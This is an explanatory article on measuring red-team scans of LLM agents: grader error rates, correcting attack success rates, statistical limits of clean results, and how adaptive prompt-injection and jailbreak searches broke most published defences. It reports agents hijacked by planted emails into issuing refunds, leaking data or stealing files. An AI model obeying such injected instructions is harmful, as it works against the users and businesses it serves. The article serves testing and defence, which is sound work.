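To measure these errors, Brokman and colleagues hand-labelled over a thousand replies from their comparison of the four suites, which used about 5,000 prompts and four models. The graders in garak did worst, with an error rate of 37 percent in detecting successful attacks. The model graders in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable on average, although PyRIT's reported success rate for conversations with Llama 3 had a margin of error of 23 percentage points. The individual figures are rough because the labels covered 40 combinations of suite,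 attack category and model, which leaves about 25 for each if the split was even.

Those results are now out of date. PyRIT's developers have since tested their graders against several hundred human-labelled examples, and they display the accuracy beside a scan's results when they have evaluated that configuration. garak now has a refusal detector that uses a small language model trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples, but the older keyword detector is still in the documentation.

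Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), from the same Fujitsu group, returned to garak in *When Scanners Lie*. They used version 0.13.2, in which 82 percent of the built-in graders were still rule-based. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models and graded every reply twice, once with garak's own graders and once with a general-purpose model, Grok 4.1. The two verdicts differed on more than 5 percent of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. The replies were identical, so the differences came entirely from the graders.

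To estimate which verdicts were right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, grade the replies in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Its verdicts matched those of garak's graders 72 percent of the time and Grok's 89 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 could share some of Grok's mistakes, but one of the researchers also labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 percent of them, so Grok was probably more accurate than garak's graders.

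Garak's own graders did better in four of the 22 categories, so replacing all of them with a model was not quite the best choice. The switch added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost about $15, so cost is a poor reason to keep a garak grader that works badly.

### Near-chance accuracy on replies that look harmful

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tests the hypothesis that graders do well in validation because the test replies are easier to judge than those that attacks produce, which may be garbled, half compliant or written in character. The study put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, to four open models using five methods, from plain requests to automated searches for wording that gets past a model's defences. A model grader called StrongREJECT flagged replies as harmful. People then scored 6,642 of the flagged replies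 from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

Only 1,437 of the replies, or 22 percent, were harmful by the human scores, so nearly four out of five of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false alarms. The paper gives "78%" beside that count, but it must have swapped its two percentages. It also reports that the number of replies falls with each step from 1 to 5, which means harmful scores, 3 or more, could make up at most 60 percent.

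The researchers next tried four other graders on 2,746 of the replies. Half of these were harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Most of the graders did little better than that. Among them, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58 percent of a larger Gemma model's. Making a grader stricter or more lenient didn't solve the problem, because harmful replies scored barely higher than harmless ones.

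Panels of graders failed too. On some requests, the four graders agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict, and when three of them misjudged a reply, the fourth usually did too, with accuracy as low as 17 percent. Erez and colleagues found a milder problem, in which a majority vote of three models was right 88.1 percent of the time by their measure, slightly less often than Grok alone.

Graders can also agree often simply because they give nearly every reply the same verdict. In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), a small study without human labels, three graders agreed with one another on 80 to 87 percent of replies. But each judged at least 90 percent of the replies to be failures by the target, and two graders that gave that verdict at random 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of replies. Similarly, in a scan where the agent refuses nearly everything, two graders can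 agree on almost every reply without agreeing on any successful attack.

The accuracy figures in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover just part of a scan, because people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This excludes most of the plain refusals. Refusals normally make up most of the replies to an attack and are presumably easier to grade. The selection also excludes every successful attack that StrongREJECT missed, so the labels provide little evidence about missed successes and much better evidence about how often a flag is right.

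The researchers corrected the attack success rates by multiplying each one by the share of flags that were right. Several rates fell considerably, and Best-of-N, which had looked like the best attack in one comparison, came last. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the grader flags any reply. A grader that wrongly flagged just one harmless reply in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 attempts. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. A suite that retries each of the shop's attacks until something works has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

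### Graders that did better, and suites that publish error rates

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, found graders much more reliable. It compared several with human labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of successful attacks that are flagged). A grader made of several cooperating models scored 0.99, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.90. A version of Llama Guard was also one of the four graders that did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The choice of replies probably explains much of the difference, since one test used only replies that another grader had flagged.

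A grader's reliability also depends on the model being tested. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test set of multi-turn jailbreaks, Llama Guard agreed with people on 93 percent of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B but only 77 percent of those from DeepSeek-7B. For DeepSeek-7B, two other graders produced attack success rates about 30 percent apart.

Graders seem to be most accurate when success is an event that someone can look up. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, counted an attack as successful only if the agent's activity log showed the specified effect. In an audit of two model graders, people agreed with 94 percent of one grader's verdicts and 98 percent of the other's, and every error they found was a false alarm.

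Two separate rates are more useful to the shop than overall agreement: the share of successful attacks that the grader flags and the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. The table gives both rates for five graders. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword rule and GPT-4 with the majority view of three experts. *Agentic Security* gives its author's rough figures for the string rules that come with most suites. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* page gives accuracy, precision and recall for PyRIT, and the table's false-alarm rates for PyRIT are calculated from these.

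| Grader | Real successes flagged | Failed attacks wrongly flagged | Human-labelled replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule (*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*) | 87% | 53% | 100 |
| GPT-4 (*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*) | 87% | 5% | 100 |
| Default string rules (*Agentic Security*) | About 90% | About 30% | None given |
| PyRIT, asking whether the target refused (Microsoft) | 96% | 28% | Several hundred |
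| PyRIT, asking whether the attack met its goal (Microsoft) | 70% | 8% | Several hundred |

The keyword rule and GPT-4 missed the same share of successes, but the rule raised 11 times as many false alarms. The two PyRIT graders both use GPT-4o. The main difference is that one checks whether the model refused and the other checks whether the attack achieved its goal. A reply that neither refuses nor helps, such as "please give me your order number", counts as a success under the first check and a failure under the second. Another PyRIT grader that checks for the goal found only 55 percent of the real successes.

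garak's developers publish grader scores too. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, some of the labels behind them come from people and some from models, and not every detector has a score. The page rates any detector with an F1 above 0.8 as "excellent". A detector that never raised a false alarm but missed a third of all successful attacks would score exactly 0.8, so one that did very slightly better would earn the top rating. Somebody relying on a scan to find faults should look at recall before F1.

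### Correcting the reported rate

If the shop knows its grader's two error rates, it can estimate how many attacks really worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, whose wider subject is when two success rates are comparable, give the relationship. Let a be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the grader flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. Then

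expected reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first term is the successes that the grader catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for a gives

a = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The shop's scan flagged 36 of 300 attempts, or 12 percent. If its grader has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.02, the estimated true attack success rate is (0.12 − 0.02) ÷ (0.70 − 0.02), or about 14.7 percent. That is about 44 successful attacks, of which the grader flagged 31 and missed 13. The other 5 flags were false alarms.

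This grader understated the problem, but it would have overstated it with a safer agent. At these error rates, missed successes and false alarms cancel out when 6.25 percent of attacks really work. Below that, false alarms outnumber missed successes. The default string rules in the table, with a TPR of about 0.9 and an FPR of about 0.3, produce many more false alarms. If one attack in 100 really works, such a rule flags about 31 attacks, about 30 of them wrongly.

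Choosing a different grader could change the shop's headline figure more than fixing the agent would. Suppose the two PyRIT graders in the table scored the same 300 replies, 44 of them real successes, with the error rates listed there. The grader that checks for refusals would flag about 115 attempts (38 percent), while the one that checks whether the goal was met would flag about 52 (17 percent).

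The corrected rate is still an estimate, and the error rates behind it are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to combine the uncertainties. If r is the reported rate, n the number of attempts, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of real successes and failures that people labelled to measure the grader, the standard error of a is approximately

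√(r(1 − r)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

If the shop measured its grader on 50 successes and 150 failures, this comes to 3.4 percentage points, so the 95 percent range is about 8 to 21 percent. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples. Taking the 36 flags at face value would give a narrower range of 9 to 16 percent, but that range ignores grader errors. Both ranges also treat the 300 attempts as independent. The real uncertainty is greater because the attempts are variants of only 15 templates.

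Because the formula divides by TPR − FPR, a bad grader's results are hard to correct. With the keyword rule in the table, every percentage point of chance variation in the reported rate becomes about three points in the estimate. If TPR equals FPR, the grader's flags contain no information and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak.

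That paper also notes that error rates measured on one model apply to another only if the grader makes each kind of mistake equally often on both. Chouldechova and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. In their example, two systems are equally unsafe, with attacks succeeding half the time against each, and the grader judges 80 percent of the replies from each correctly. On one system its errors are mostly missed successes, so the reported success rate is 46 percent. On the other they are mostly false alarms, so the reported rate is 60 percent.

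Their example is hypothetical, but they cite real cases of uneven grading. Researchers found that a rule-based grader and a GPT-4 grader both often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Grading errors can also depend on the type of attack. Attacks that append strings of nonsense may make a model produce confused text, which some graders count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each system and each method of attack.

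### Labelling a sample by hand

The shop can measure its own grader with an ordinary spreadsheet. Before anyone reads a reply, somebody should write down what counts as a successful attack. For the refund attacks, success might mean that the agent issued or promised a refund the policy doesn't allow. An offer to pass the request to a manager wouldn't count. Labellers shouldn't see the grader's verdicts, and two of them should label some of the same replies independently. If they often disagree, the definition probably needs rewriting, and the grader's instructions may need the same change.

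The sample must include replies that the grader didn't flag, since that is where the missed successes are. One person could read all 300 of the shop's replies in a day or so, which is probably the best plan for a scan of this size. Larger scans need random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies. Suppose the shop labels all 36 flagged replies and a random 100 of the other 264. It finds that 31 of the flags are right and 5 of the 100 unflagged replies are successes. Five percent of 264 is about 13, so the estimated total is 31 + 13 = 44. This is the same as the earlier estimate, but the shop didn't need to know the grader's error rates in advance.

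By Wilson's formula, 5 in 100 is consistent with a rate between about 2 and 11 percent, so the grader could have missed about 6 to 30 successes. The shop has already checked every flag, so it can narrow that range only by labelling more of the unflagged replies.

It is easy to miscalculate the grader's TPR from such a sample. If the shop labelled 36 replies from each group, it would expect to find 31 successes among the flagged replies and about 2 among the others, and might conclude that the grader catches 31 out of 33, or 94 percent. But the 36 unflagged replies represent 264, so after scaling up, the grader catches 31 out of 44, or 70 percent.

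The shop should repeat the calculation for each type of attack, at least separating typed messages from planted emails and English from Spanish. The grader might be nearly perfect in English but useless in Spanish, and the overall figure wouldn't show it. The shop also needs a fresh sample for a second agent, for the same agent on a new underlying model, and whenever the grader changes. PyRIT's developers treat any change to a grader's model, instructions or temperature (a setting that controls how much its answers vary) as creating a new grader, whose accuracy they have to measure again.

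## Reading the attack success rate and a clean result

After labelling replies by hand, the shop estimates that about 44 of its 300 attempts, or 14.7 percent, succeeded. That rate applies to 15 templates and the variants the suite made from them. The board will probably read it as the success rate for dishonest customers, and expect about one fraudulent email in seven to win a refund.

### What the rate is a rate of

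There is no register of attacks to sample at random, as a pollster samples names from an electoral register. The people who write suites collect attacks that others have published or that are easy to automate, while a fraudster uses whatever seems likely to work on this shop. Suppose one of the 15 templates works every time. If fraudsters hear about it, nearly all their emails will use it and succeed. If no fraudster ever thinks of it, almost none of their emails will succeed, yet the scan's result would be the same.

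*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a system's score on a fixed list of questions from its score across all similar questions. The second score is less certain because the list includes only some of those questions. For the shop, the first score covers these 300 messages and the second extends to others the suite might have generated, but neither covers the messages that fraudsters send.

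*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean test puts no upper limit on the real failure rate unless something links the test inputs to real use. An agent's failures might all come from inputs that are rare in the test but common in real use. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This comparison is limited because most chatbot users aren't attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would allow a better one.

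Random sampling does work when there is a population to sample. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) drew 3,000 cases at a time from 4,961 recorded sessions and calculated an upper limit on the chance of meeting a kind of failure not yet seen. The shop could likewise replay a random sample of last year's customer emails and get an unbiased estimate of the failure rate for ordinary customers. The rate for fraudsters is harder to estimate because they can change what they send.

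### When two rates are comparable

Buyers often want to know which of two products is safer, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates is often not a valid way to find out. They say a comparison is sound if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each does so accurately. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The new treatment could look better even if it had no effect, and adding patients wouldn't fix the problem.

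One published comparison of jailbreaks had much the same flaw. It reported that a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89 percent of goals against Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, and GCG on 31 percent. The researchers generated only one reply per goal for GCG, compared with 392 per goal for Generation Exploitation, eight at each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 for the grader. With 392 tries, an attack that works one time in 100 succeeds at least once 98 percent of the time. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but these two figures don't show that it is.

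Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of simply repeating requests. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and put each to Llama 2 7B 50 times, undisguised, at a setting that makes replies highly random. For 83 percent of the requests, the grader counted at least one reply as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88 percent with about 50 attempts per request, and many of the others had done much worse. The graders differed, so the gap between 83 and 88 percent means little. Much of the success credited to the jailbreak methods may have come from repeated attempts.

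Another problem with those 160 requests is that some weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked whether complying with the ten requests about political activities would break the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. It clearly would for one request, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Yet the original study had reported success rates above 80 percent in this category as a failure to enforce the policy. Many of the requests asked only whether the model *could* do something. A suite makes the same mistake if it asks the shop's agent "can you give refunds?" and counts "yes" as a breach.

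Differences between categories in one report are hard to interpret too. If 20 percent of privacy attacks succeed and 5 percent of fraud attacks do, the agent may be weaker on privacy, or the privacy attacks may be better.

None of this matters much to a team that only wants to find faults, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt that use. A confirmed refund to a fraudster is a fault, however many attempts it took. Their objection applies to ranking products. According to a VentureBeat comparison, buyers can't rank products from developers' own figures on prompt injection. Anthropic published rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI published a single score against known attacks, and Google published nothing for its Gemini 3 models.

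### What repeated attempts do to a rate

Anthropic gives attack success rates per attempt and per scenario in its system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 5. In the coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. The per-scenario rate is the better guide for anyone whose attackers can try 200 times, because the per-attempt rate alone would make the model seem nearly immune.

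It isn't possible to calculate one figure from the other. If an attack has probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If every attempt had a 0.56 percent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would produce at least one success in 67 percent of scenarios, or about 27. The actual number was 13 because the successes were concentrated in some scenarios. They were even more concentrated in the computer-use tests, where all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios. The average success rate was 0.54 percent, but the rate in that scenario was about 7.5 percent.

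The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of coding attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes may be noise, but a vendor could truthfully advertise the drop in successful attempts.

The success rate also grows more slowly with repeated attempts when some attacks are more likely to work than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against the model 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If every attack had been equally likely to work, the last figure would have been 99 percent. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*,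 Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for this by estimating how the odds vary from goal to goal. Using 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They also found that one jailbreak method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A suite that tries each attack only once could therefore lead the shop to fix the less dangerous of two weaknesses.

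### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the shop fixes its agent and reruns the same scan. The suite flags 6 of the 300 attempts. A reviewer reads those six replies and finds nothing wrong in any of them, so the scan has no confirmed successful attacks.

The true rate could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in 300 attempts is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5 percent when p is 0.99 percent. This is the 95 percent upper bound, since any higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. The "rule of three" approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 3/300, or 1 percent.

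That assumes somebody would have noticed a success. The shop's grader catches only 70 percent of successes, and nobody has read the other 294 replies. The scan puts an upper limit of 1 percent on the rate of successes the grader can detect, so the limit on all successes is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 percent. Reading the 294 replies and finding no successes would bring that limit back to 1 percent.

At a success rate of 1 percent, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300). So even on generous assumptions, the clean scan can't rule out a 95 percent chance that a fraudster as persistent as the suite would get a refund. The shop might accept that risk for refunds, where the order price limits each loss, but it probably shouldn't for customers' personal data. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 independent attempts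 with no successes.

Kaur thinks critics have become too dismissive of clean results, and has a point where failures are common. Suppose the shop is unsure whether its agent fails 1 percent or 0.5 percent of the time. A clean run of 300 independent attempts multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 4.5. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the factor is only 1.16, so the shop has learned hardly anything from the scan.

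Kaur also asks for a "positive control", a system known to be unsafe that the tester can use to check that the attacks work. The shop's unrepaired agent serves as one, because the same scan produced about 44 successes against it. The second scan is therefore good evidence that the repairs stopped those attacks, but it is no evidence about faults that neither scan could find.

Willison (2026) described a more impressive clean result, in which 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an AI agent by email all failed. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05 percent on the success rate. The attempts came from people trying to win, so they are more relevant to the shop than templates are, though many of the emails presumably used the same few ideas.

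The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and VentureBeat reported attack results for the same model in two other settings. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. A clean result in one setting is therefore very weak evidence that the model is safe in another.

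### Fifteen templates and 300 attempts

The 1 percent bound also depends on the 300 attempts being independent, but variants of one story tend to succeed or fail together, so each further refusal of the same story adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction, the design effect. If m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between variants of the same template, then

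design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

A correlation of 0 means the variants are unrelated, and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. Dividing 300 by 10.5 leaves the equivalent of about 29 independent attempts, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 10 percent.

This is an approximation, and probably a pessimistic one. The design effect corrects the variance of an average, and Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into a formula for independent trials is only a rule of thumb. Kaur prefers the beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own success rate. At a correlation of 0.5, the model's probability that all 20 variants of a template fail is

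(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) … (1 − p/20)

After one failure, the next variant has half the original chance of succeeding, and after 19 failures it has a twentieth. Across 15 templates, this gives an upper bound of about 5.5 percent. If the variants always succeeded or failed together, the shop would in effect have run 15 tests, and the bound would be 18 percent. Ten percent is a fair round number to give the board. To report one percent, the shop would need evidence that the variants succeed or fail independently.

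The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a clean scan can't test it, because when every attack fails, there is no way to see which variants succeed together. The first scan's 44 successes can be used to test it. If most of them came from three templates, the correlation is high, and if they were spread evenly over all 15 templates, it is close to zero.

The same problem affects scans that do find something. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends grouping related questions, such as translations of one question, into clusters when calculating standard errors. But *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that such methods need about 50 clusters, and the shop has 15. In simulations with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave ranges of the right width at every sample size.

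A better remedy is to write more templates with fewer variants of each. With 60 templates and five variants each, the scan still makes 300 attempts, but at the same correlation they are worth about 100 independent ones, and the rough bound falls to 3 percent. Writing 45 new templates takes more thought than translating old ones, which may be why suites so often contain translations instead.

### Averages, grades and percentages "compliant"

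Suppose one template gets the agent to reveal another customer's address in all 20 variants, and the other 14 templates never work. The attack success rate is 6.7 percent, which a dashboard might show as "93 percent compliant". If the shop adds 300 easily resisted attacks, such as requests for rude limericks, compliance rises to 97 percent even though the same 20 attacks still reveal the address.

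In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers tried to hijack an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and make it perform five malicious tasks. On average they succeeded 57 percent of the time, or 80 percent when they tried each attack 25 times. But the tasks differed greatly in severity. One was sending a harmless email to a stranger, while another was stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. A reader can't tell from the average that running a malicious script was both highly damaging and frequently successful.

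Public scorecards condense results further. AgentReady's *AgentGPT* (2026) gives an AI agent 60 points for resistance to hijacking, although four of the five hijacking attacks worked. Another part of the same scorecard labels the agent "Proven safe" based on five formal rules. 0DIN's *claude-fable-5* rates that model "Low Risk", with an average attack success rate of 0.65 percent. This rate matches 33 successful attacks in 5,049 probes, but the scorecard lists the 33 under "Probes Passed", so a hurried reader could conclude that the model failed the other 5,016.

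An average success rate is reasonable when the failures are about equally bad, as with 15 ways of getting the same refund. Otherwise the shop should set a separate limit for each kind of harm and list each severe attack confirmed to have succeeded. The limit for attacks that reveal customers' addresses should be zero confirmed successes.

### Comparing two versions of one agent

Attack success rates are most useful when the shop compares its own agent before and after a change, using the same attacks, settings, number of attempts and grader. This comparison works even though the templates aren't a sample of what fraudsters send. Suppose nine templates produced successful attacks before the repairs and none did afterwards. If the repairs had made no difference, each of the nine would have been as likely to get worse as to get better, and the chance of all nine improving would be 1 in 512.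 That calculation counts templates instead of attempts, so the similarity of the variants doesn't affect it.

Anthropic ran this kind of comparison with a fixed set of 1,130 prompt injections. The chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent for Opus 5. But it cautioned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result wasn't directly comparable, because the contest that supplied the attacks had used that model as a target, and that some other companies' models may have had extra safeguards switched on.

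Small improvements are hard to detect even under a fixed protocol. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 independent prompts for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. The comparison is also less useful if the engineers wrote their fixes while looking at the same 15 templates, because the agent may have learned to refuse those stories and little else. Testers can easily check for this by hiding a few templates from the engineers.

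### What a report has to disclose

Published results often omit what readers need to interpret them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule may not mean zero. It could be 0 out of 10, or 4 out of 1,000 rounded down. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received one.

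Official guidance only partly covers scans. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, explicitly leaves red-team testing out of its best-practice document for automated evaluations. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department, is more general. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. Applied to the shop's second scan, with details from Kaur's reporting template, that comes to something like this:

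| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Customer emails don't get the agent to issue or promise refunds outside the policy |
| Target | Versions of the model and instructions, the tools connected, and the filters switched on |
| Attacks | 15 templates with 20 variants each, where the templates came from, and the routes they used |
| Attempts | One per variant, with no retries |
| Result | 300 attempts, 6 flagged, none confirmed, with a count for each template |
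| Grader | Its version, its 70 percent detection rate, and the number of labelled replies behind that rate |
| Upper bound | Roughly 14 percent, allowing for similar variants and missed successes, for attacks like these only |
| Interests | The shop tested its own agent, and any link between the suite's owner and the model's maker |

The shop doesn't need to publish the attacks themselves. ISED advises evaluators to leave out of public reports any details that would help an attacker, and to share those details securely with trusted parties. A large customer that relies on the result could reasonably ask to read the 15 templates under a confidentiality agreement.

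## Comparing the scan with an attacker who adapts

The shop's second scan had no confirmed successes, but the suite wrote all 300 messages before it sent the first one. A fraudster can read each reply before writing the next message. If the agent says it refused a refund because the manager's approval came without an exception code, the fraudster learns that exception codes exist and can mention one in the next email.

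### Why the strongest attacker sets the standard

Security engineers generally judge a defence by the strongest attacker it has to face rather than the average one. A fraudster who finds wording that works can use it on every order and share it with others.

No defence could meet this standard against an attacker who could do anything, since a large enough bribe to the shop's staff gets past any filter. Engineers therefore specify what the attacker can see and send, how many tries are allowed, and how much computing power is available. They usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a convention for which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites an 1883 work on military ciphers. They also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. Breaking a good cipher takes more computing than anyone has, and a defence that falls to a day's work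 on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips doesn't have that kind of security.

A realistic attacker might have a customer account with the shop, the published returns policy and a subscription to a good language model, and might send 200 emails. The 300-message scan represents a weaker attacker, who sends prepared emails and never reads the replies.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, released their study in October 2025 and also published it at USENIX Security 2026, a major security conference. They examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these had shown attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests, which used either fixed lists of attacks or general-purpose attack programs with small budgets.

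For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Most were automated loops, in which a program proposes an attack, scores how close it came, keeps the most promising versions and tries again. The attacks succeeded at least 90 percent of the time against 10 of the 12 defences. Against the other two, they succeeded 71 percent of the time for PIGuard and a little over 80 percent for Data Sentinel. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so grading errors probably don't explain the result.

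The most useful figures for someone reading a scan come from AgentDojo, a public set of tests. In each test, an agent does an office task, such as handling email or booking travel, while reading planted instructions. The table compares one fixed template that comes with AgentDojo with an automated search that gets up to 800 tries at each case.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
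|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
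| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares the agent's actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the template never worked, even with no defence. A scan built on that template would have given a perfect score to an agent that the search could hijack in three cases out of four, and couldn't have shown whether any defence helped.

The search didn't need many tries either. Where it succeeded, the median number of tries was between 13 and 46 against Gemini, depending on the defence, and between 38 and 110 against GPT-5 Mini. The shop's scan sends 300 messages, which is enough to try this sort of attack on several goals, but it doesn't use earlier replies to choose later messages.

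PIGuard has the best figures in the Gemini columns, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 percent without a defence to 39 percent. A report that included only attack results would show PIGuard as an improvement.

There are good reasons not to apply these rates to a commercial product. Nasr and colleagues tested published defences, mostly one at a time, while a careful company would combine several and monitor the agent, although the researchers say that stacking filters didn't stop the attacks either. They also deliberately gave the attackers a lot of computing power, to find out whether a defence could be broken and not how much it would cost. In one method, the attacking model received the technical section of the paper describing the defence, then ran 32 sessions of five rounds on each case. The study tested each defence in roughly the way its developers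 had, so a rate of 98 percent against one and 71 percent against another doesn't show which is better. It left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks would have failed in most of the cases chosen.

The template columns are also a bit unfair to scans, because a suite sends many templates rather than one. The search had up to 800 tries and the template had one, so some of the gap must come from the extra tries alone.

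In *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of persistence from the effect of learning from refusals. They gave an attacking model the same number of tries at a target under two conditions. In one, every try was independent, and in the other, the attacker saw the result of each try before making the next. The attacker succeeded more often when it saw the results, and the advantage was larger when it had more tries. Learning from refusals therefore helps an attacker more than persistence alone, and a suite that only repeats its attacks can't do it.

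### How large the gap was in 2026

Several groups have since measured the gap on newer models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against fixed and adaptive attacks. The success rate of the most effective attack on each defence, averaged across defences, was 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

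The size of that rise is uncertain. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, to save money. He and colleagues describe those 40 as a "vulnerable subset". If they were easier to attack than the rest, part of the rise comes from the choice of cases.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between fixed and adaptive jailbreak attacks, using HarmBench requests for both. The fixed attacks were adversarial prompts that other researchers had already computed. The two adaptive attackers, X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo, are programs that rewrite a prompt in response to the target's reply.

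| Target | Precomputed attacks | X-Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26% | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 40% | 98% |
| GLM-5.2 | Near zero | 16% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | Near zero | 28% | 19% |

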